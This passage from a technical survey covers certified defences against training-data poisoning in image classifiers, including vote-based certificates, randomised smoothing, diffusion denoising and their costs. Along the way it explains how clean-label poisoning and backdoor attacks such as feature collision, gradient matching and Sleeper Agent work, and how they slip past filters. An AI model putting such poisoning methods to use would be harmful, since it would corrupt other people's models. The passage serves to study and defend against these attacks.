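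ScaLabelCert is exact only for networks of infinite width. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network also had no non-linear activation, so it could compute only a linear function of the SimCLR features. This is far from a certificate for a deep network that learns from pixels. EnsembleCert can use other certificates for its voters. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried it with ordinary finite linear classifiers and the interval bounds of Sosnin and colleagues. This again gave higher certified accuracy than plain vote counting, but the calculation was so slow that they tested only a few parts.

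### Is altering a picture the same as changing its label?

All of these guarantees apply only if the training pictures are unchanged. Yet Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their method as the first certified defence against clean-label attacks too. They argue, in passing and without a proof, that altering a picture until its features no longer match its label is "theoretically equivalent" to changing the label until it no longer matches the features.

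In their model, the score is Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ, and flipping a label changes one yᵢ. Altering an image changes X, and since every αᵢ depends on X, this can change the influence of all the other examples as well.

In a small example, each picture has two features. Three training examples lie at (1, 0) with the label +1, and three lie at (−1, 0) with the label −1. The target lies at (−1, 3). The learner uses least squares without a penalty and chooses the smallest weights if several sets fit equally well. It learns the weights (1, 0), which give the target a score of −1.

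Each flipped label, on either side, raises that score by one third. Two flips leave it at −1/3, so the prediction is still negative, but a third brings it to zero and a fourth makes it positive. An exact certificate would therefore guarantee this prediction against two flips.

Now the attacker leaves all the labels alone and moves one of the positive examples from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1). The weights (1, 0.5) fit all six examples perfectly, and the target's score becomes

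1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5.

Altering one example has reversed a prediction that withstands two flipped labels. The six original examples all lie on a horizontal line, so they contain no information about the vertical direction, and the learner gives the second feature a weight of zero however they are labelled. The moved example is the only one with any height, so it alone determines that weight. The target lies three units up, which makes its prediction very sensitive to the weight.

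More clean data doesn't help against altered pictures. With 3,000 examples at each of the two places, the prediction would withstand 2,999 flips, but moving a single example to (0.5, 1) would still give the weights (1, 0.5) and a score of +0.5. So no fixed ratio can convert a certificate against flipped labels into one against altered pictures.

Without a penalty, the size of the move hardly matters in this example either. If the attacker moves one positive example only to (0.995, 0.01), the weights that fit all the data are again (1, 0.5). Rosenfeld and colleagues do use a penalty. With six examples and λ = 0.01, the tiny move leaves the target's score at −0.98 and the attack fails, but the larger move still succeeds, with a score of +0.49. A penalty limits what an attacker can do with a given change in the features, but the certificate against flipped labels does not limit the size of that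 change. In feature collision, a change that is hardly visible in the picture can be large in the features.

### When the equivalence would hold

A guarantee against r flipped labels does cover an altered training set if relabelling at most r of the original examples would lead to the same prediction. This can happen in the linear model above, where an example with features x and label +1 has the same effect as one with features −x and label −1. If the attacker moves a positive example from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and keeps its label, the model is the same as if they had only flipped its label. But this equivalence requires the attacker to reflect the features through the origin, and an attacker has no reason to restrict themselves to such changes.

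Feature collision does not satisfy the condition in general. It creates an example that has the target's features and a label that is wrong for the target. The target is not in the training set, so there may be no original example nearby whose label the attacker could flip to get the same effect.

DPA's proof assumes the attacker controls the vote of any base classifier whose part of the training data contains even one poison, whether that poison has a false label or altered pixels. A certificate that counts votes this way would therefore cover r altered pictures just as it covers r flipped labels, provided that altering a picture doesn't move any picture to another part and that the base classifiers share nothing the attacker can influence.

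Semi-supervised DPA meets neither condition. It sorts images by their pixels, so altering one image can shift every image between its old and new positions in that order into a different partition. A defender could prevent this by assigning images to partitions according to a record number that the attacker can't change. The method also relies on a shared encoder, which is harder to replace.

EnsembleCert would need new calculations even if both conditions held, because its larger guarantees come from counting how many flipped labels each voter can withstand. A voter that withstands nine flips may fail after one altered picture, as the voter in the least-squares example would. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that their method could combine counts of altered pictures in the same way, but they describe efficient clean-label certificates for the base classifiers, which would supply those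 counts, as "still an open challenge".

### When the encoder learns from the poisons

The SimCLR encoder in semi-supervised DPA trains on every picture in the training set, without labels. Levine and Feizi allow this because they assume that the unlabelled data are trustworthy. If an attacker can alter even one picture, the change may affect the features that all 1,000 base classifiers use. The proof then no longer limits how many votes the altered picture can affect, so even a prediction certified against 392 flipped labels has no guarantee against it.

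One altered picture may do little harm in practice, since an encoder trained on 50,000 pictures probably changes little when one of them changes. But the proof gives no way to quantify this, and there is evidence that learners can be sensitive to poisons among unlabelled data.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. These methods usually predict labels for the unlabelled pictures and then train on those predictions. The attacker inserts a series of blended pictures that change gradually from a correctly labelled picture of the desired class to the target picture. Training spreads the label from one blend to the next until it reaches the target. Poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to make models mislabel chosen test pictures, and the more accurate learning methods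 were more vulnerable. A limit on flipped labels would not apply to this attack because the attacker supplies no labels.

Contrastive learning, which includes SimCLR, is also vulnerable to poisoning. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis studied models that learn to match pictures with captions from the web. They found that an attacker who controlled about three of three million examples could make the model misclassify a chosen picture. Their poisons pair a picture with a misleading caption, and a caption works much like a label, so this is not a clean-label attack on SimCLR.

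Neither attack targeted semi-supervised DPA. Its encoder doesn't predict labels, so Carlini's chain of blends has no obvious way to spread a label through it. The two results undermine the assumption that unlabelled data are safe to use unchecked, but they don't show how many poisons would break this defence.

The encoders that Rosenfeld and colleagues used show how a defender might reduce the risk. For the 1s and 7s, they trained the encoder on the other eight digits. For Dogfish, they trained it on ImageNet without the pictures labelled as dogs or fish. Someone who poisons the 1s or the dogs cannot influence these encoders. For CIFAR-10, however, they used SimCLR features. A separate encoder solves only part of the problem, even if nobody has poisoned its training data. In the least-squares example, the features were fixed in advance, and one altered input still reversed the prediction.

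### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Before training, some defenders use label sanitisation, which deletes or relabels examples whose labels seem wrong. This is a natural response to flipped labels, because a picture of a cat labelled "dog" will usually have other cats as its nearest neighbours. But it gives no guarantee, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful attacker can often get past it. Clean-label poisons present a different difficulty because their labels are already correct.

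In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) observed that a clean-label poison can still appear mislabelled in a network's feature space. If feature collision gives a frog picture the features of a chosen aeroplane, the picture's nearest neighbours in feature space are mostly other aeroplanes, but its label is still "frog". Deep k-NN finds each training example's k nearest neighbours in the network's last feature layer and deletes the example if its label is not the most common one among them.

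A poison's nearest neighbours can include other poisons, which share its label. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend setting k to more than twice the number of poisons, so that aeroplanes outnumber poisons among the neighbours. The defender doesn't need to know the exact number of poisons if k is large enough.

Peri and colleagues tested their Deep k-NN filter on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons for CIFAR-10. Every set had fooled an undefended network. With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and only 0.6% of the clean pictures, and all 16 attacks failed. A filter that deleted the 1% of examples furthest from the centre of their class caught 395 of the poisons. Against Convex Polytope, Deep k-NN again removed nearly all the poisons, but it also removed 4.3% of the clean pictures. They concluded that it detects over 99% of the poisons in both attacks.

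The conditions in those tests made filtering easier. The network that supplied the features had already trained on clean data. In the Convex Polytope test, it had trained on 48,000 clean pictures, and the filter only had to check 500 fine-tuning pictures. A defender who trains a network from scratch on data of unknown quality has no such features. If they train an encoder on the same data, the poisons can influence the features meant to expose them.

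Both attacks also work by placing poisons close to the target or around it, which is what the filter is designed to detect. Other clean-label attacks don't need to do this. The altered point in the least-squares example lies at (0.5, 1), and its two nearest neighbours are the remaining positive examples at (1, 0). For any k up to four, Deep k-NN keeps it, and the attack succeeds. For k = 5, each example's neighbours are all the others, and the filter deletes the whole training set. Six points are far too few to test the method fairly, but they show that a poison can be harmful even when its label matches those of its neighbours. Gradient matching, published a year after this defence, selects poisons for the direction in which they push the parameters, and this doesn't require them to be among examples of the target's class.

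Choosing k is difficult when some classes are small. If a class has only 200 examples and k is much larger than that, most of the neighbours of each example will come from other classes, and the filter might delete genuine members of the small class. A k small enough to avoid this could let a few dozen poisons placed close together outvote the clean examples around them. Peri and colleagues propose a procedure for unbalanced data, but they do not prove that it catches every set of poisons within a given budget.

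## Guarantees for altered training inputs

Randomised smoothing can protect against altered pictures if the defender adds noise to the pictures instead of the labels. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) presented label noise as one case of a method that uses other types of noise against other poisoning attacks. For clean-label attacks, the natural choice is Gaussian noise on every pixel. The resulting certificates are valid, but they only cover alterations far smaller than those attackers use.

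### Noise on every training picture

The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in the training set, trains a model on the noisy images and records its prediction for the test image. They repeat this with fresh noise, perhaps a thousand times, and take the majority vote as the final prediction.

The proof treats the training set as one long list of numbers. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values in each picture, the list has about 154 million entries. If the attacker adds a change δᵢ to picture i, the whole list moves a distance

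R = √( Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖² ),

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The possible noisy training sets form a round cloud around the original list, and the attack shifts that cloud by R. Along the direction of the shift, the old and new clouds look like two bell curves of width σ whose centres are R apart. In every other direction they are identical.

Let p be the share of noisy training sets that lead to the answer "bird". In the worst case, these are exactly the sets that lie furthest from where the attacker is moving the cloud. The attack then reduces the share to

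Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as

R < σ Φ⁻¹(p),

so the right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, it is 0.58. As with label noise, 1,000 unanimous models show with 99.9% confidence only that p exceeds 99.3%, for a radius of 0.62. Training 10,000 unanimous models would raise the radius only to 0.80.

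The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which is why it works for such a long list. But R limits the combined changes to all the training pictures. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, in the usual 256 brightness levels. A radius of 0.62 covers an attacker who changes every pixel value in one picture by 2.8 levels, or every pixel value in eight pictures by one level. If the attacker spreads the changes over 500 pictures, each pixel value can change by only an eighth of a level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

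Certificates against altered test pictures use the same formula, but the radius only has to cover changes to a single picture. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of up to 0.5 to the test picture. A similar radius is much less useful when it has to cover the combined changes to 50,000 training pictures.

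### Noise without sampling, and sampling with a different noise

RAB, a defence against backdoors by Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023), adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set and to the test picture. The trigger then counts towards the same total as the poisons. If the attacker alters m training pictures by ε each and the test picture by ε_te, the distance is

R = √( m ε² + ε_te² ).

Even very strong noise gives a small certified radius. With σ = 1, equal to the full range from black to white, 1,000 unanimous models certify a radius of 2.46. On MNIST, this guarantee covers an attacker who turns up to six pixels from black to white across the entire training set and the test image combined.

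BagFlip, by Yuhao Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), combines bagging with discrete noise. With a fixed probability, it replaces each pixel value with a random one, and it does the same to labels. The certificate limits how many pixel values the attacker may change in each image, but not how much each value may change.

BagFlip's guarantee covers changes to a limited number of values, which suits a trigger that is small and conspicuous. A three-by-three patch that goes from black to white changes only 27 values of a colour picture, but its ℓ2 norm is 5.2, far beyond the radius that Gaussian noise usually certifies. Most clean-label attacks instead change nearly every pixel slightly. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip certifies no more than plain bagging against these attacks, because a limit on the size of a change does not limit the number of pixels that change.

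BagFlip also treats the label as one more pixel, so labels and pixels must have the same number of possible values and the same noise. It therefore can't certify a ten-class problem with black-and-white pictures if the attacker can also change labels.

### Limiting the number and the size of alterations together

Rose and Oprea combine bagging with Gaussian noise or several other kinds of noise. Their certificate uses both limits on a clean-label attacker, who can alter at most m images and change each by at most ε. Plain bagging doesn't use the limit on the size of each change, while RAB does but trains every model on every poisoned image.

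The sum is difficult to compute directly because 60,000 training pictures and samples of 100 give 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible ordered samples, each with its own distribution of noisy versions. Rose and Oprea pair each sample from the clean data with the sample at the same positions in the poisoned data. The two samples differ only in the poisons they contain. With s poisons, the distance between them is at most ε√s, so pairs with the same s have the same limit. The sum therefore needs only 101 terms, one for each value of s from 0 to 100.

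To compare the clean and poisoned versions, they use f-divergences, a family of measures defined by

D_f(P′ ‖ P) = the average under P of f(P′/P),

where P′/P is the ratio of the two probabilities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The KL divergence in the label-noise certificate belongs to this family. So does the hockey-stick divergence, which carries the same information as the privacy profile in the analysis of private training. An f-divergence between two mixtures is never larger than the average divergence between their paired parts, which justifies the pairing.

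The defender computes limits on one or more of these divergences and then searches for the worst vote shares that the limits allow. The only unknowns are the shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes combined after the attack. If the winner still leads in the worst case, the prediction is certified. Extending this method to a new type of noise or a new limit on the attacker requires only a new divergence formula, whereas earlier approaches required a new proof.

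The simplest member of the family is total variation, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can change. For Gaussian noise it is at most

τ = Σₛ P(s) × [ 2Φ( ε√s / 2σ ) − 1 ],

where P(s) is the chance that a sample contains s poisons. Each class's vote share can change by at most τ, so a lead of more than 2τ is safe. The next table applies this formula to an attacker who alters 300 of 60,000 pictures, with samples of 100 and σ = 0.5.

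| Largest change to each picture (ε) | τ | Lead required (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 33.0 |
| 1 | 28.5% | 56.9 |
| 2 | 38.0% | 76.0 |
| Any | 39.4% | 78.8 |

The last row is the requirement for plain bagging. Using the hockey-stick divergence as well can lower these requirements.

Without sampling, the same noise and 10,000 unanimous models would give a radius of 1.6, which covers only two pictures altered by 1 each. Sampling helps so much because a sample of 100 contains 0.5 poisoned pictures on average. To cover m poisoned pictures, σ must grow in proportion to ε√m without sampling, but only to ε√(mk/n) with samples of k pictures out of n, which is about 24 times smaller in this example.

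### Experiments with sampling and noise

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and computed certificates with 99.9% confidence. They also used two-class versions of each dataset. Plain bagging was always more accurate without an attack, since noise makes pictures harder to recognise. Gaussian noise was usually the best choice. Uniform noise was competitive only when the attacker's limit was on the sum of the absolute pixel changes and fewer than about 1.2% of the pictures were poisoned. Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, was slightly better than Gaussian noise under the same kind of limit once the poisoned share reached 1.5%.

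The benefit of limiting the size of each change disappeared quickly as the limit ε grew. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, the certificates tolerated many more poisons than plain bagging when ε was 1, but hardly any more when ε was 2. The table above shows the same pattern. A change of 2 spread evenly over an MNIST image is about 18 brightness levels per pixel, close to the 16 levels that many clean-label attacks use.

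CIFAR-10 pictures have more pixel values, so changing each value by the same number of levels produces a larger total change. A change of 16 levels to every value has an ℓ2 norm of 3.48. Rose and Oprea used noise with a σ of 0.35 for that dataset, which would leave the noisy versions of a clean picture and its poisoned copy about ten standard deviations apart. The noise would hide almost none of the change, and the certificate would be no better than plain bagging's. They therefore recommend bagging alone when the attacker can make large changes.

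The combined method clearly outperformed RAB against clean-label backdoors. The task was to tell 1s from 7s when the attacker could change each poisoned example and the test picture by up to 1. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, while the combined method still certified over 45% of the test pictures at 2%. But always answering "1" would do at least as well, so 45% has little practical value on this task.

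In another test, the attacker could change labels as well as pixels. Adding noise to the labels helped only on the two-class datasets, because the label is the model's only information about what to learn from a picture. For distinguishing 1s from 7s, strong noise on both labels and pixels gave certificates against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set.

Rose and Oprea acknowledge that they don't understand well how a defender should balance sampling against noise. Smaller samples and stronger noise both reduce the effect of poisons but also make the models less accurate.

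### Removing the noise before training

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, tried to recover some of the accuracy lost to noise. They add the noise, remove it with a diffusion model (a network that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones) and then train on the cleaned pictures.

A June 2025 revision renamed the paper *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* and clarified in the abstract that the certificate limits the ℓ2 norm. The detailed figures below are from the 2024 version. Both abstracts report that the defence cut the success of seven attacks to 0–16%.

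Diffusion models expect a particular mixture of picture and noise,

√α × picture + √(1 − α) × noise,

where α depends on the denoising step. This is the same as adding noise with standard deviation √((1 − α)/α) and then scaling the result down. The defender therefore chooses the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ² and runs the denoiser once. For σ = 0.25, α is 0.94.

The proof still holds because the denoiser, like the training algorithm, works only on the noisy pictures, so it can't undo the noise's protection. The radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p), and the defender can use any training method. For certification, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on σ.

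The paper defines the attacker's budget as the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the changes to individual images. The Gaussian proof covers larger changes, since it only requires the square root of the sum of the squared norms to stay below the radius. If an attacker alters 500 images equally, the guarantee therefore holds for changes of up to about 1/22 of the radius per image, rather than the 1/500 that the paper's definition allows.

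The proof requires that nothing except the noisy pictures carries information from the poisoned training set into the model. The diffusion model must therefore be trained on data the attacker couldn't alter. One of the paper's suggestions for raising accuracy breaks this requirement, because the defender trains for a few passes on the original, possibly poisoned pictures before continuing on the denoised ones. Hong and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds, but the starting weights now depend on poisoned pictures that had no noise added, so the smoothing proof no longer applies. Later in the paper, they offer their accuracy improvements only to defenders who don't need a certificate. The gain was small, at roughly half a point to one point when models trained from scratch with σ at 0.25 or 0.5.

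The proof still holds when training starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, provided the pretraining data are clean. In a test with gradient-matching poisons and σ = 0.25, pretraining raised accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0%, and none of the attacks succeeded.

### What denoising did to real attacks

For their attack tests, Hong and colleagues adapted the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues and made defence harder by raising the largest allowed pixel change from 8 levels to 16. They also built versions of the attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm of the change instead. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, and each result is an average over 100 attacks on different targets.

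When the learner fine-tuned a pretrained network, light denoising stopped nearly all Bullseye Polytope attacks. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time. With denoising at σ = 0.1, it succeeded 4% of the time under the ℓ2 limit and never under the pixel limit, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

Training from scratch was harder to protect. The table shows results for gradient matching when the attacker knew the network's architecture.

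| Noise σ | Accuracy | Attack success, pixel limit | Attack success, ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 9% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 46–47% | 9% | 11% |

Noise with σ = 0.25 cut the attack success rate from 34–71% to 3–10%, including the results for unknown architectures. Accuracy fell from 90–92% to 72–76%. The abstract's "negligible drop" in accuracy therefore applies to fine-tuning, not to training from scratch with this much noise.

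Some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary mistakes. A model with 46% accuracy that spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes will pick the attacker's class 6% of the time without any poison. That may be why the success rate under the pixel limit rises again at σ = 0.5.

Light denoising can also fail completely or even help the attacker. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time at σ = 0.1 when the attacker knew the network. Under the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 raised the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack, from 40.5% to 66.5%, while stronger noise (σ = 0.25) lowered it to 19.5%. The certificate doesn't cover backdoors because the defender adds no noise to the test image.

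### Comparison with other defences

Hong and colleagues then tested four other defences against the same attacks under the pixel limit: private training, ordinary adversarial training, Run-Off Election and friendly noise. Friendly noise (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) adds a little random noise and noise that the defender computes in advance to do little harm to accuracy. Each cell lists accuracy first and attack success second.

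| Defence | Bullseye Polytope (fine-tuning) | Gradient matching (from scratch) | Sleeper Agent (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | 93.9% / 7% | 76.0% / 4% | 74.8% / 5% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% / 96% | 66.5% / 2% | 69.0% / 6% |
| Friendly noise | 90.2% / 10% | 87.6% / 8% | 87.4% / 14% |
| Run-Off Election | not applicable | 70.2% / 10% | 68.6% / 12% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.1 | 93.5% / 0% | 86.5% / 9% | 86.0% / 17% |

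According to the paper's abstract, denoising reduces attack success the most and preserves accuracy best. The results in the table support this only in part. Denoising was the most effective defence against Bullseye Polytope, with accuracy close to the best. But gradient matching succeeded less often against three of the other four defences than against denoising, and Sleeper Agent succeeded less often against all four. Friendly noise also gave slightly higher accuracy than denoising in both of those tests. Each result is based on only 100 attacks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

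Even when denoising is stronger, it is not clearly better than private training. With σ = 0.25, gradient matching succeeded only 3% of the time, but accuracy was 71.9%, below the 76.0% for private training.

Adversarial training failed almost completely against Bullseye Polytope. Hong and colleagues suggest that the poisons already resemble the altered pictures that such training would create, so the training changes them little. Zhang and colleagues had designed their attack on adversarial training to have this property. In a separate comparison, the Deep k-NN filter removed 431 of the Bullseye Polytope poisons but only 31 of the gradient-matching ones, which don't need to lie near the target.

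Denoising changes only the data, so the defender can clean a training set once and then train one model in the usual way, whereas Run-Off Election needs 250 models for every training set. Success rates don't measure this practical advantage. But Run-Off Election certifies some predictions against arbitrary alterations to a few pictures, and training a single model on denoised data gives no comparable guarantee.

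### How far the proofs are from the attacks

An attack that changes every pixel value by 16 levels moves each CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of 3.48. Altering 500 pictures this way moves the training set by 3.48 × √500, or about 78, which is about 126 times the certified radius of 0.62. Hong and colleagues allowed a change of 6.43 per picture in some of their ℓ2 attacks on fine-tuning. For 500 pictures, that totals 144, or 233 times the radius.

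The gap may be twice as large, because the attack sizes are based on pixel values between 0 and 1, while the denoising formula uses values between −1 and 1. If σ is on the −1 to 1 scale, a radius of 0.62 is 0.31 on the 0 to 1 scale.

Adding more noise can't extend the guarantee to a distance of 78. Even with 1,000 unanimous models, the defender would need σ to be about 32, which is 32 times the difference between black and white, and no model could learn anything from images that noisy.

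The next table compares this certificate with two that allow any change to a picture. The figure for private training comes from the rough calculation based on Saxena and colleagues' settings.

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Alterations covered | Test pictures to which this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, σ = 0.25 | One picture by 2.8 levels, or eight by one level | Those on which 1,000 models agree |
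| Deep Partition Aggregation, 50 parts | Four pictures, any change | At least half |
| Private training | 17 pictures, any change | Those on which 95% of models agree |

If the attacker changes every pixel value by 16 levels in the four pictures that Deep Partition Aggregation covers, the total distance is 7, eleven times the smoothing radius. Smoothing covers more pictures than Deep Partition Aggregation only when the changes are tiny. It would cover about 24,600 pictures if the attacker changed a single pixel value by one level in each. None of the three certificates comes close to covering the 500 pictures in the attack tests.

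In those tests, training a single model on one denoised copy of the data was often enough to defeat the attack. The certificate covers the majority vote, and for a single model it gives only a probability. If 99.3% of the models answer "bird" before the attack, each new model has at least an 89% chance of answering "bird" after a change of half the certified radius. At the full radius, the guaranteed chance falls to 50%, and at the size of the real attacks it is practically zero. The low success rates observed for seven existing attacks do not follow from the theorem.

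Hong and colleagues contrast this with attacks on test images, where a practical attack may reduce accuracy to about 55% when the defender can certify 50%. Poisoning attacks fail even with changes too large for the defender to certify anything. Hong and colleagues suggest that current attacks may not make full use of the changes they are allowed, or that the certificate may be too loose.

The certificate is loose for real learners. Its worst case is a learner that weights every pixel value in the training set by the attacker's change to that pixel, adds up the results and switches its answer when the total crosses a threshold. No ordinary training method works this way. A more careful version of the same argument wouldn't tighten the certificate, because the radius is already the largest that can be proved for Gaussian noise from the vote share alone. A tighter certificate would have to use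 facts about the learner or the data. Rose and Oprea's method doesn't use such facts, but they suggest doing so in future work.

The attacks also appear to be weak. With σ = 0.1, gradient matching succeeded 9% of the time under the pixel limit and 54% under an ℓ2 limit of comparable size, so the shape of the alterations strongly affects success. Nobody had optimised either version to survive denoising. An attacker who expects the defence could include random noise and the denoiser when computing the poisons, much as Geiping and colleagues did with random cropping and flipping.

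## What certification costs on deep networks

Certificates for deep networks usually require either training many models or using a much smaller network than usual. The table compares the main methods. In the attack tests by Hong and colleagues, an undefended CIFAR-10 network was about 92% accurate, though the methods in the table did not all use the same architecture. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) contains the largest test of voting, which used 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

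| Method | Models trained | Training time | Work per prediction | Accuracy without an attack | Largest case shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), 50 parts | 50 | 1.2 GPU-hours | 50 networks | 70% on CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet, up to 16 narrow ResNet-50s |
| Run-Off Election | 250 | Roughly 2 to 6 GPU-hours | 250 networks | 69–70% on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Diffusion denoising | 10,000 | 1.7 GPU-days | 10,000 networks | 92% to 58% on CIFAR-10, depending on noise | CIFAR-10 |
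| Private training | 100 to 1,000 | 3,125 noisy steps per model | 100 to 1,000 networks | 76% on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Interval bounds | 1 | 1.3 to 9.6 times ordinary training | 1 network, plus a bounding pass to certify | Unchanged, unless the defender clips gradients | Last layers of a steering network |
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | Ordinary training | 1 model, plus up to an hour of solving to certify | Unchanged | One linear layer, 320 examples |

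Some of these entries are estimates. Levine and Feizi measured 1.49 minutes for each of DPA's 50 models and 0.58 minutes for a model trained on 1/250 of the data. The range for Run-Off Election comes from multiplying each of these times by 250 models. The number of models for private training comes from the earlier rough calculation with Saxena and colleagues' settings. The 76% comes from Hong and colleagues' attack tests, so a vote at those settings could have higher or lower accuracy.

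The figure of 1.7 GPU-days for diffusion denoising seems to leave out the denoising itself, because training 10,000 models at 15 seconds each already takes that long. Each model needs a freshly noised copy of the training set, so the diffusion model must also process 50,000 images 10,000 times.

### Where the costs come from

In a voting defence, each poison can narrow the winner's lead by two votes, so a certified radius of r requires at least 2r models. Each example trains only one model, so training 2r models takes less than 2r times the work of training one on the full dataset, though every model adds some fixed overhead. In Levine and Feizi's timings on CIFAR-10, total training time rises from 1.2 hours with the training set split into 50 parts to 2.4 hours with 250 and 5 hours with 1,000. The greater drawback is the drop in accuracy, from 70% to 45% over the same range.

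Smoothing and private training need many models because the defender has to estimate vote shares from a sample. If n models out of n agree, the most that the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence is that the winner's share exceeds

p = 0.001^(1/n).

With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, going from 10,000 unanimous models to 100,000 would raise the certified radius only from 0.80 to 0.95. Training 100,000 models at 15 seconds each would take over 17 GPU-days.

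Private training also takes more memory or time for each model than ordinary training. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which the software can compute without computing each example's gradient separately. Private training has to clip each example's gradient before adding the gradients together. Storing 128 separate gradients for a network with 11 million parameters takes about 5.6 gigabytes. The defender can save memory by processing a few examples at a time, but that takes longer.

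Interval bounds also require limits on every example's gradient. Multiplying matrices of intervals takes at most four times as much computation as ordinary multiplication. CROWN, the tighter method, takes much more computation for large networks. With m layers of n neurons each, its work per example grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for ordinary training. Sosnin and colleagues' method took less than twice as long as standard training in only two of their four timings, although they describe this as typical. A training step took 53 seconds instead of 42 for the steering network, and 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10 for the retinal scans.

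The running time is therefore modest, and the main drawback is that the bounds widen until they are useless. Larger batches and fewer passes through the data slow the widening but can make the model worse. The method has been taken as far as the steering network, which predicts a steering angle from a camera picture using several convolutional layers followed by dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five driving videos, then retrained only the dense layers on a sixth, filmed in difficult light, whose labels an attacker might have shifted. The certificate covers the retraining and assumes the first five videos were not poisoned.

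With mixed-integer programs, the solver takes nearly all the computing time. Sosnin and colleagues gave it eight processor threads and an hour for each problem. To help it, they retrained the model on many candidate attacks and gave the solver the most damaging one. With four or fewer flipped labels, this search could try every possible attack and find the answer without the solver. A training set of 100 examples has about 3.9 million ways to flip four labels, but 75 million ways to flip five and 1.2 billion ways to flip six, where the solver ran out of time.

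### One-off costs and running costs

A defender trains the networks once per training set but has to run all of them for every prediction. If a service answers a million queries a day, a 50-model vote needs 50 million network runs a day and a 10,000-model vote needs ten billion. The defender also has to store them all. For DPA, certifying a prediction adds almost no computation, because the same votes determine both the prediction and its radius.

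With interval bounds, an ordinary prediction takes as much compute as it does without the defence, since there is only one network. The defender runs the extra calculation only for predictions that need a certificate. This suits a hospital that wants guarantees for a few scans better than it suits a spam filter.

A mixed-integer program includes the test inputs in the same problem as the training run, so certifying a new input requires solving the program again. The solver works faster if it starts with tight limits on the model's output for each test input, but finding the exact limits means first solving two more problems per input, each about as hard as the original. Sosnin and colleagues instead calculated one pair of limits that held for the whole test set.

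When someone adds a picture to DPA's training set, the defender only has to retrain the one model trained on the part of the data that includes the picture. Smoothing adds noise to the whole training set for every model, so the defender has to retrain them all. Private training also requires retraining all the models, because any of them might have used the new picture.

### Smaller voters

Each DPA voter learns from a small part of the data, so it may not need a full-sized network. Wang and Feizi divide the width of every layer by √k, where k is the number of voters. Computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so each narrow network needs about 1/k as much. In theory, all k networks together need about as much computation to make a prediction as one full-sized network. Training should take less computation than it would for one full-sized network, because each example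 passes through only one narrow network.

The test used the 1,000-class subset of ImageNet. The values in the last column follow from the rule that the radius cannot exceed half the number of voters.

| Voters | Total training time | Time for 50,000 predictions | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top 100 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 52.53% | 97.03% | 0 |
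| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 32.06% | 91.95% | 2 |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 23.57% | 86.85% | 4 |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 18.29% | 83.17% | 8 |

Training took less compute than for a single model, but prediction with 16 voters took almost six times as long. Some of the work, such as scoring 1,000 classes in the final layer, shrinks only in proportion to the network's width, and it makes up most of the computation once the network is narrow. The saving should be larger for tasks with few classes.

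The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. One model trained on a sixteenth of the data is right 10.93% of the time, and combining 16 of them by vote raises this to only 18.29%. With 16 voters, the best possible certificate covers eight insertions among 1.28 million pictures, or 0.0006% of the data. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest training a single small model first, which took them about 0.2 hours, to see whether a given number of parts leaves enough data in each. If that model is poor, the vote probably will be too. The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests much the same limit on the number of parts.

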